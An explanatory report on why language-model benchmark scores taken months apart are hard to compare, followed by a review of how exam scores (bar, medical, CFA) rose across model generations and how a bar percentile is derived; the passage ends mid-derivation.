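# Rapid gains between language-model releases and the difficulty of interpreting benchmark results taken months apart

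## What a benchmark score depends on

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a method for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare language models. Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are programs that produce text by predicting how it should continue. Benchmark scores are the usual evidence that one model is better than another. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam that its predecessor had failed. Developers now release models weeks apart and testers revise the tests almost as often, so scores from September and October may not measure quite the same thing, even if the benchmark has the same name.

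For example, on 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's newest model at 59 on the Intelligence Index, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests models independently, and the index is its weighted average of several benchmarks. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published at that model's launch four weeks earlier, gave Argon a score of 53, which would make the gain only six points.

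The index had changed in between. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* shows that the 53 was an average over ten benchmarks. The day before Carbon's results came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped three of those ten, revised three others and added two new ones. Argon scored 50 on the new version. Nine is the better figure because it compares the two models on the same tests. The change also affected the hallucination rate, which is roughly how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know. On the revised questions, the rate rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon. Comparing Carbon's 11% with the 15% reported for Argon in September, before the revision, would wrongly suggest that the rate had fallen.

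Such traps are common because models and the index both change quickly. Gemini 4 Neon, which followed on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI moved even faster with GPT-6 Sol, one of its cheaper models. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced it a week later and scored four points higher on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Sol was out by mid-November. The index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' version history.

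### From training to test

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers (often many billions) that define it. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which is long and expensive, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training comes later, costs less and shapes how the model answers. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer can repeat post-training often, so a new release does not always require a new pre-training run. Companies seldom disclose what they changed.

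The name a developer gives a model can refer to a snapshot, which is a dated version whose weights are meant to stay fixed, or to an alias, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which had three dated versions and a default that could move at each release. Researchers use the term drift when a system's answers change over time while its name stays the same. The best-known case comes from Chen and colleagues' 2023 comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-4.

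Most people use a language model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the software that serves the model, its default settings, standing instructions from the provider and tools such as web search. The model can change while everything the user sees stays the same. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app, which kept its name. Michaelov and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot reliably attribute such a system's behaviour to its language model, because they cannot run the model separately. Outsiders can run an open-weight model separately, since anyone can download and keep its weights.

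To test a model, an evaluator needs a harness, which is the set of prompts (the text given to the model), tools and code that delivers each question to the model and collects its answer. Evaluators repeatedly face three choices when setting up a harness.

A benchmark score depends partly on whether the prompt tells the model to work through the problem step by step before answering. This is called "chain-of-thought" prompting, and the instruction can be a single sentence. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared four widely used harnesses for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that only two included such an instruction.

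A benchmark score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the more likely candidate. The default temperatures in Epoch AI's four harnesses ranged from 0 to 1.

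Reasoning effort matters most of the three today. Many recent models write out their working unprompted, and this setting controls how much they write before answering. On the new version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. That 23-point gap between two runs of one model is larger than the nine-point gap between Carbon and Argon.

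### The six parts of a score

A score, then, is the joint product of six things: the weights (W), the serving software (V), the instructions and settings (I), the questions (Q), the marking (M) and chance (e). In symbols,

S = f(W, V, I, Q, M) + e

where f stands for the score that the system would average over many runs. If two scores differ and only the weights have changed, the difference between them is the effect of the new weights plus whatever chance contributed to each run. If anything else has changed as well, its effect is mixed in. Hence the rule for reading any two results: a difference can be credited to the model only if the other five parts were held fixed or their effect is known. Chance is the odd one out, since nobody can hold it fixed. Evaluators can only estimate its size and shrink it by running the test more often or on more questions.

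The other parts matter too, including the settings. Neon led Carbon by one point on the index, 61 to 60, but Neon was running at a higher effort level than Carbon offered. With both models at "high", they tied. At equal effort, Neon's advantage was its lower price, at less than half of Carbon's standard cost per task.

The serving software can affect a model's score even when the weights are identical. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different commercial providers and found that every model's score varied between providers, partly because some providers cut answers short. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps, the harness affected scores more than any other part of the test set-up. Switching harnesses changed scores on a set of programming tasks by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model.

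New questions can move every score at once, or move different models in opposite directions. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in* reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 of the index arrived in January 2026. Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at 53 before the October revision, after which Argon scored 50 and Astra 57. Testers have good reason to change a test when it is saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, or contaminated, meaning its questions or answers are in a model's training data. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA-Diamond from the index in September because of saturation. But scores from before and after a revision are not directly comparable, so Raschka, who publishes a gallery of models with their index scores, stores the date of each data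 pull.

A benchmark score depends on how answers are marked, though this matters little for multiple-choice questions. For open answers, evaluators now often use another language model as the marker, and that model can be replaced between tests. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its marking models and reported that scores rose slightly as a result, although the models under test had not changed. A month later, it raised the time limit for checking programs on one benchmark from 60 to 300 seconds, so that slow but correct code no longer counted as wrong.

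Readers can sometimes infer from published scores which part has changed. Carbon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's separate index for coding agents in late October and 55 three weeks later. Over the same period, Claude Opus 5.5, from a different company, fell from 62 to 58. Two unrelated models are unlikely to get worse by the same four points, so the cause is more likely something they share, such as the questions or the marking. Artificial Analysis gave no explanation in its November article, though one of the component benchmarks had just come out in a new version.

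Holding everything fixed can make a comparison unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network in which nine countries and the European Union develop methods for testing AI, recommends always marking both models the same way. In the guide, whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the aim. To measure behaviour, meaning what a model does in response to a given prompt, the evaluator should keep them constant. To measure capability, meaning what a model can do under suitable prompting, the evaluator may have to adapt them to each model. This approach seems right, but once each model has its own prompt, part of any difference in score reflects how hard the evaluator worked on each.

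### An eight-point gain, taken apart

In an invented example, a hospital tests a commercial model in March on 200 multiple-choice questions about drug doses, and it answers 140 correctly, or 70%. In September the hospital runs the same questions on a product with the same name, which answers 156 correctly, or 78%. The serving software has not changed, but the provider has switched the name to a new snapshot of the model, and the default reasoning effort has gone from medium to high. The hospital has also replaced its marking program. The old one accepted only replies that ended in the form "Answer: B", while the new one also recognises "the correct option is B".

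Luckily the hospital kept its March answers, and the provider still offers the old snapshot. So the hospital can fill in the missing combinations.

| Snapshot | Effort | Marking | Correct of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (March result) | Medium | Old | 140 | 70% |
| Old | Medium | New | 146 | 73% |
| Old | High | New | 154 | 77% |
| New | Medium | New | 154 | 77% |
| New (September result) | High | New | 156 | 78% |

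Three of the eight points come from the marking. Chance did not affect that figure, because the hospital marked the same 200 answers twice. The other five points are harder to divide between the new snapshot and the higher effort level, because the two improvements overlap. The new snapshot beats the old one by four points at medium effort but by only one at high effort, since the extra working lets the old snapshot solve most of the problems that the new one already solves at medium effort. The new model's advantage can therefore be stated only for a particular effort level.

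Chance makes even these figures doubtful. One percentage point on this test equals two questions. When Epoch AI ran one open-weight model on GPQA-Diamond, a test of almost the same length, under various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch saw variation of that size even when it changed nothing. The hospital would therefore also need the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measured score, before crediting the new snapshot with any improvement.

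If the provider had withdrawn the old snapshot, the hospital could still have re-marked the March answers, but it could not have separated the effect of the new weights from that of the higher effort. It would know only that the deployed system scored five points more under the same marking. That might be enough to decide whether to keep using the product.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

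Running a test again can mean three things, and people often use the words for them interchangeably. Repeating a measurement means running the same test on the same system again, as Epoch AI did when it found that results varied with an unchanged set-up. Repetition shows how much results vary by chance, but not whether they are right, since a faulty marking program will make the same mistake every time. NAAIMES warns that answers can vary even with the temperature set to 0, for instance because of how the provider's computers group requests together, so repetition is still necessary.

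Reproducing a result means starting from the same weights, questions and code and checking whether the reported number comes out. Epoch AI did something close to this when it compared developers' own GPQA scores, for models released between 2023 and 2025, with results from its own standardised runs. Most of the developers' figures agreed closely with its own, which is reassuring, though GPQA is among the simpler benchmarks to run. Reproduction also depends on good records, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep the full set of questions and answers, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. Many published scores come with less than that. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST released as a draft for comment, described consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge".

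Researchers can still test whether a finding holds on another system after the original model is gone. One claim worth testing this way is that more reasoning effort brings higher scores. On the October version of the index, this held for three models between low and maximum effort: Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol gained 20. It did not hold for Gemini 4 Neon on at least one of the component tests, a set of questions about long professional documents, where the model scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the next level up.

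## How exam scores rose between releases, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. With GPT-4, the company published a table comparing the new model's exam results with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. Researchers in law, medicine and finance have since extended the comparison to newer models. Scores rose almost everywhere, but the size of the gains is much harder to determine because the prompts, question papers and marking often changed along with the model.

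### The table of March 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results on 34 exams and contests, from school tests to theory papers for wine waiters. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 26 of them, the same on seven and lower on one. A selection:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law school admission (120 to 180) | 149 | 163 |
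| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
| Biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 46% | 77% |
| GRE Writing, for graduate school admission (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Language (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

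On the bar exam, OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, a figure that other researchers dispute.

In three of the seven ties, GPT-3.5 already had the top grade. All three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American pupils take for college credit. The other four ties were GRE Writing, the two AP English exams and AP World History. These all include essays, which OpenAI's markers judged for the quality of the writing, so GPT-4 may not have written much better essays than GPT-3.5. The scales are also coarse, with AP grades running only from 1 to 5, so a model can improve a good deal without gaining a whole grade.

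OpenAI took its questions from official past papers or from practice exams in commercial study books. For multiple-choice questions, it showed the model some worked examples, asked for an explanation and took the answer from that. It developed this method on one paper for each exam and, in most cases, ran the model once on a different paper. It also ran the essay questions only once, so the table doesn't show how much chance affected any one score. OpenAI searched the training data for the exam questions and, if leaving out the ones it found changed a score, reported the lower score.

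The two columns also differ in how the models were tested. GPT-4 could see the images in exam questions, while GPT-3.5 handled only text and got a placeholder. OpenAI also ran GPT-4 without images, which allows a fairer comparison. Without them, the number of exams with a gain falls from 26 to 24, and the gain on the quantitative part of the GRE falls from 16 points to 10. OpenAI also usually took GPT-4's answer directly from its explanation but asked GPT-3.5 for the letter in a separate step. It attributed this difference to a code mismatch it discovered afterwards, and believed the effect was minimal.

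### Inside the bar exam result

Most US states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license lawyers. Candidates spend six hours on 200 multiple-choice questions (200 points), three hours on six essay questions (120 points), and three hours on two practical tasks, such as drafting a legal memo from a file of documents (80 points). States set the pass mark between 260 and 273 out of 400.

Outside collaborators ran this exam for OpenAI, and Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, describe how they did it. For the multiple-choice part, they bought a full-length practice paper made up of official questions from past exams. They ran each model three times with each set of prompts and settings and averaged the results. Because they tested most of the GPT models then available, their results show the progress by generation:

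| Model | Multiple-choice questions correct |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 8.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 22.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 23.9% |
| text-davinci-001 (GPT-3) | 34.2% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 45.1% |
| Early version of ChatGPT | 49.2% |
| Early version of GPT-4 | 75.7% |

Guessing would score 25%, and the average student scores 68%. Scores rose more from ChatGPT to GPT-4 than from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, but the gains varied by subject. The score rose from 48.5% to 88.1% in contract law, but only from 67.8% to 79.7% in property law. GPT-4 still scored below the average student in constitutional law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs.

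The size of the gain also depends on which GPT-3.5 result is used. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, December 2022) reported 50.3% for text-davinci-003, five points more than the same model scored in the later study. The higher figure came from the best combination of prompt and settings across 107 sample exams, while averages in the 2022 study were between 42% and 46%. The two studies also used different question papers. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), the press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, compared GPT-3.5's best result of 50% with GPT-4's average of 75%, which made the gain look smaller than it was.

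Katz and colleagues took the questions for the written parts from the July 2022 exam. They gave the models one part of each question at a time, lightly reworded, because this produced more detailed answers. The practical tasks were too long for the public version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI supplied a version that could take in more text. Two co-authors, a law professor and an attorney, then agreed on marks out of 6, guided by sample answers that state bars publish. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both written parts, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the practical tasks.

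That gave GPT-4 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks, or 297 in all, one fewer than in OpenAI's table. ChatGPT got 116, 60 and 37, or 213. Just over half of the 84-point difference comes from answers that the researchers marked themselves. They tried to be strict, and colleagues who saw samples judged the answers at least as favourably. But each mark out of 6 is worth 33 exam points across the two written parts, so if other examiners had given GPT-4 one mark less on average, its total would have been about 264. That would pass in Alabama and Minnesota, which require 260, but fail in New York and Illinois, which require 266. If the examiners had been equally strict with ChatGPT, the difference between the models would not have changed, so the gain is more certain than the pass. A year after the first announcement, *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article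 on language models in legal practice, noted that nobody had replicated the experiment.

### Release dates and development dates

GPT-4 launched 104 days after ChatGPT, but the improvement did not happen in that time. According to the appendix to its report, OpenAI tested a GPT-4 snapshot from 16 December 2022 on the biology olympiad exam, sixteen days after ChatGPT's release. So a model that scored twice as high as GPT-3.5 on that exam existed almost three months before the public could use it.

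GPT-3.5 was older than ChatGPT's launch date suggests. Bommarito and Katz quote OpenAI's description of the GPT-3.5 series as trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. They also predicted that a language model would pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in the near future. Their paper is dated 2 January 2023, when OpenAI already had its December snapshot of GPT-4. That snapshot may already have been able to pass, though nobody has published a bar exam score for it.

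The "GPT-4" column in the table combines results from three snapshots. OpenAI used one from 1 March 2023 for most multiple-choice questions, an unfinished one from 23 February for the written answers, and the December one for the olympiad. An AP grade based on both kinds of question therefore combines scores from two versions. This may matter little for multiple choice, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on those questions, on average, before and after post-training with human ratings of its answers. OpenAI reported no such comparison for essays.

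A later release date does not guarantee a better model either. McGee and Sadler (2025) gave three models the same graduate statistics exam in *Maximizing Diver Score by Examining Discrepancies in Diver Competency and Judges' Marks*, which is about ChatGPT despite its title. GPT-3.5 scored 41, GPT-4 scored 82 and GPT-4o-mini scored 72. GPT-4o-mini was the newest, but OpenAI had built it to replace GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT, not to beat GPT-4. The exam had only 16 questions, so the ten-point difference between the top two is weak evidence that GPT-4 is better.

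### Medicine

Doctors in the United States must pass a three-part licensing exam, the USMLE. To pass, candidates need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. For *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (2023), Kung, Cheatham and colleagues gave ChatGPT the official sample questions from June 2022, except those with images, and had two physicians mark the answers independently. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT performed at or near the pass mark.

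How close ChatGPT came to passing depended on the testing procedure. Kung and colleagues put each question to it in three formats, and physicians marked the answers right, wrong or indeterminate. On Step 1, ChatGPT scored 75.0% on open-ended questions when indeterminate answers were excluded, and 36.1% on ordinary multiple choice when they were included. The first score is a comfortable pass and the second a clear fail, although the model and the questions were the same. Measured against the same GPT-4 score, the gain would be 38.9 points larger from the lower starting point than from the higher one.

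Nori, King and colleagues (2023), from Microsoft and OpenAI, avoided this in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* by testing both models themselves with the same prompts. They used two sets of official practice questions and included five worked examples in each prompt. On the larger set, of 2,173 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 53.6% and GPT-4 scored 86.7%. On the smaller set, of 376, the scores were 58.8% and 86.7%. The article's text reports an improvement of over 30 points on both sets, but its own scores show a gain of 28 on the smaller one. Without the worked examples, all four scores fell by between two and five points, but the difference between the models changed by less than two.

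*Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* found a similar jump on the German medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5 answered 58% of 937 questions correctly, just below the 60% pass mark, and GPT-4 answered 85% correctly. Students averaged 76%.

Later gains on the American exam are smaller because scores were already close to the maximum. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, averaged 95.2% across the three Steps. That is only 2.9 points higher than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but GPT-5 got more than a third fewer questions wrong.

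The best series of scores for three model generations on the same exam comes from radiation oncology. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology* (2025) used 293 questions from a 2021 exam for American doctors training in that field. Averaged over five runs, GPT-3.5 scored 62.1%, GPT-4 78.8% and GPT-5 92.8%. GPT-5's runs all fell between 92.3% and 93.0%. The study attributes the improvement to genuine advances in the models because the questions and marking were the same. That is largely fair, but GPT-4 had earlier scored 74.1% on these questions through the ChatGPT website. The 78.8% came from OpenAI's API with a fixed prompt, so the means of access may account for almost five points. The 2021 exam had also had more time to enter GPT-5's training data than GPT-4's.

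A model's family name can be as misleading a guide to its score as its release date. On 150 questions written in the style of a medical physics certification exam, *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025) found that GPT-5 answered 136 correctly and GPT-4o 125. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the new family, answered 110 correctly.

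By October 2026, researchers were testing GPT-6 Sol on questions from exams for specialist training in rheumatology. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) asked every question three times and counted how often all three answers agreed, to check for chance variation that OpenAI's single runs in 2023 could not reveal.

### Finance

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification has three exams. Level I consists of separate multiple-choice questions, and Level II of multiple-choice questions about longer cases. Level III adds written answers. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers had found that GPT-4 could pass Level I but not Level II, and that GPT-3.5 could pass neither.

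Patel and colleagues collected eight mock exams with 980 questions and ran old and new models on all of them. The table shows some of their results when the prompt told the model to think step by step:

| Model (snapshot) | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
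| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

All six of the 2025 models in the study passed all three levels by the pass marks that researchers use, which for Level III is an estimate of 63%. The highest Level I score, 97.6%, went to Gemini 3.0 Pro when it answered without the instruction to think step by step. (The article's abstract assigns this figure to Level II by mistake.)

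The size of the gain depends heavily on that instruction. Without it, GPT-4 scored 73.3% on Level I and GPT-5 scored 96.1%, a difference of 23 points, compared with 16 when the instruction was included. The instruction helps the older model much more because newer ones reason before answering anyway. It also raised GPT-4's Level II score from 55.7% to 69.9%, which turned a fail into a pass.

Rerunning the old models also showed how much a model's score can differ between studies. When answering directly, GPT-4 scored almost exactly the same on Level I as it had in 2023, although the new exam papers had only about half the share of calculation questions. With step-by-step prompting, its score rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. GPT-4o's score on the written part of Level III rose more, from 46.2% in a 2024 study to 66.7%. Patel and colleagues attribute this to different exam papers and probably a newer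 snapshot of the model. Measured against the 2024 figure, GPT-5's 71.8% would be a gain of 26 points, but its gain over GPT-4o on the same exam papers was five points.

Level III remains the models' weakest level. GPT-5 got a quarter of its multiple-choice questions wrong, and Gemini 3.0 Pro answered eight fewer of the 132 correctly than its predecessor. The results are also less reliable than those for the lower levels. Patel and colleagues used official practice papers for Levels I and II but had to use a commercial publisher's mock exams for Level III, and these may be easier or harder than the real exam. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, marked the written answers. Patel and colleagues warn that such markers tend to favour long answers, which could explain part of the benefit from step-by-step prompting.

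An earlier study, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, 2025), measured how much scores depend on the marker. It tested 23 models on mock Level III papers and had both GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader mark the same 989 essay answers. The human gave 5.6 points more on average, and 14 points more for GPT-4.1's own answers. o4-mini ranked first when GPT-4.1 did the marking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first when the human did. GPT-4.1 may have been harsher because it was prompted to be strict. The models differed most on the essays, even though those marks were the least certain. On multiple choice, the best models all scored between about 71% and 77%.

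Practice exam results are also harder to interpret when the examining body keeps its scoring secret. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 93.4% of the questions on a sample exam in US privacy law. The real exam converts answers into a score out of 500 by an undisclosed formula, so they could only estimate that the pass mark was between 66% and 83% correct. GPT-5 scored well above that range, but if a model scored 75%, it would be unclear whether it had passed.

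### Law since GPT-4

GPT-4 had scored 163 on the LSAT, but newer models answer almost every question correctly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for several models from 2025 on an official 77-question test. DeepSeek-R1 missed one question, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two each, and Claude Opus 4 missed five.

Follow-ups to the bar exam result have been less satisfactory. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reported 75.0% for GPT-4o on the multiple-choice part, compared with 75.7% for GPT-4, and concluded that the two were comparable. But GPT-4o had answered only 20 sample questions, so one more correct answer would have put it more than four points ahead. In 2026 Descrybe, a legal software company, tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 bar questions and assessed their reasoning as well as their answers. LawNext's *AI built for law outperforms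 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reported that Descrybe's own product did best. The company launched that product the same day, so an independent test is needed to confirm the result.

Indian law exams offer a better comparison, because one team tested old and new models in the same study. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 25 points below the average of the top human candidates on a test for admission to postgraduate law courses. GPT-5 scored 12 points above that average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14 points above it.

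Newer models can still fail essay exams. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models released long after GPT-4 wrote essays for the Thai bar exam, and most of them scored below the usual pass mark of 15 out of 30. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five scored between 8 and 12. Three models passed by those scores, though the paper's text gives the number as two. Of 42 human students, 15 passed.

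The American series is ending because the Uniform Bar Exam is being replaced. NCBE (2026), which writes the exam, announced that ten states and other jurisdictions had switched to a new version in July 2026, with the rest of the country to follow over the next two years. The new exam is scored from 500 to 750, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) warns against comparing its scores with those on the old scale. A future model's score on the new exam will therefore not show how much it has improved on GPT-4's 298.

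### Exam gains and professional work

Newer models clearly score higher than older ones on these exams. Several teams ran both on the same questions, in different professions and countries, and found gains far too large to be explained by prompts or marking. The size of each gain is less certain. On the CFA exam, for example, GPT-4 trailed GPT-5 by 16 or 23 points. It is even less certain what the gains mean for the work that the exams are supposed to prepare people for.

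Some early accounts treated GPT-4's exam result as proof that it could do legal work. BestColleges' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 is Here. It’s Passing More Exams* listed becoming a licensed practitioner of law among GPT-4's accomplishments, although passing a simulated exam does not give anyone a licence. Illinois Tech described the result as proof that an AI program could perform complex legal tasks as well as people or better. Katz and colleagues were more careful, writing that GPT-4 might still invent sources and misread facts, and that people should stay involved in its use for the foreseeable future. *Caveat Lector* argued that a single pass is weak evidence of how a model would handle real legal problems.

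Exam scores can overstate how well a model would do in practice. Some of the medical questions that Nori and colleagues used refer to an image, which their text-only version of GPT-4 could not see. It still answered about 70% of those in the larger question set correctly. One question describes a man who has had heartburn for ten years and refers to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the correct cause from five options. When asked how, it replied that the case history pointed to acid reflux and that its choice was the most common cause of that condition. The reasoning was sound and the exam technique good, but both relied on someone having already written up the history and narrowed the possibilities to five.

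Tests on realistic cases can fill some of the gap. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology* reported a score of 92.8% on the exam and also tested GPT-5 on descriptions of real patients. Specialists rated its recommendations for correctness, completeness and invented content, and compared them with the treatment the patients had received. Despite the exam score, the study's full title refers to a "persistent need for expert oversight".

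## How a raw exam score becomes a percentile

GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 out of 400 put it at about the 90th percentile, according to OpenAI. A percentile is the percentage of people in a comparison group who scored lower. Other estimates put the same score at the 68th, 62nd or 45th percentile. The estimates differ because each compares GPT-4 with a different group of people. Choosing that group is the last of several steps in converting marked answers into a percentile.

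### From marks to a scaled score

The multiple-choice half of the Uniform Bar Exam, known as the MBE, has 200 questions. The raw score is the number of correct answers on the 175 that count; NCBE is trying out the other 25. One sitting's questions may be harder than another's, so NCBE converts raw scores to a scale of about 40 to 200 to make them comparable.

The method is called equating. Each exam contains a small set of questions from earlier exams, chosen to resemble the exam as a whole. If this year's candidates do better on the repeated questions than earlier candidates did, they are a stronger group, and their scaled scores should be higher on average. If they do equally well on the repeated questions but worse on the new ones, the new ones are harder, and NCBE adjusts the scaled scores to compensate. Case (2020), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Scaling Written Test Scores to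 the MBE*, explains that a scaled score of 135 therefore represents the same proficiency in any year. Equating also means that nobody can know before the exam how many correct answers a given scaled score will require, as NCBE's *How is the MBE Scored?* points out.

Katz and colleagues wrote in their March 2023 draft that 62% correct gives a scaled score of roughly 136. In their own results, ChatGPT's 49% became 116 and GPT-4's 76% became 157. Each extra percentage point added about 1.5 scaled points across this range, so converting raw scores to scaled scores hardly distorts the size of a gain.

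NCBE cannot equate the written half, because it has only a few questions and candidates would remember them. Examiners mark the answers on a scale such as 1 to 6, and a statistical adjustment then gives the written scores the same mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) as the same candidates' multiple-choice scores. In Case's example, the essay totals have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5.2, while the multiple-choice scores have a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 15. A candidate with an essay total of 29 is 11 points, or 2.1 standard deviations, below the mean, so the scaled score is 140 − 2.1 × 15, or about 108.

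This adjustment is needed because examiners tend to mark essays against each other. An average essay gets a lower mark in a pile of excellent ones than in a pile of poor ones. The average mark also tends to be the same in February and July, even though the February candidates are weaker as a group.

Katz and colleagues did not apply this step to GPT-4's essays. They converted the average mark of 4.2 out of 6 into the same proportion of the 200 points for written work, which is 140. This looks reasonable near the pass mark, because a 4 out of 6, which they describe as generally a pass, becomes 133 points, half of the 266 that New York requires. But a real written score depends on how the other candidates did, and nobody knows what these two markers would have given the average candidate of July 2022. The 140 is therefore less certain than the other half of GPT-4's score.

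### Four groups of candidates

NCBE did not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, searched OpenAI's report and website for the source of GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure and found none. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in the draft by Katz and colleagues, who placed GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". The chart came from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. In February 2019, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile there.

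Most February candidates have already failed the exam at least once. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Two years later, 35% of the repeaters passed, compared with 62% of the first-timers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Lower scaled scores in February are expected, as The Bar Examiner's *Scaling* notes, and are a sign that the scale is working. But because the February group is weaker, the same scaled score earns a higher percentile in February than in July.

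Martínez therefore looked up GPT-4's score on the most recent July chart he could find, and then estimated its rank in two narrower groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

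He estimated the rank among first-time candidates because repeaters bring down the overall scores in July too. Repeaters make up about 23% of July candidates nationally and score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half.

No chart exists for the last two groups, so Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. NCBE does publish first-timers' mean multiple-choice score, 143.8. Since scaling gives the written half about the same mean, he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He inferred the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

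σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark and μ is the mean. The share of candidates who failed determines z, the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a bell curve has that share below it.

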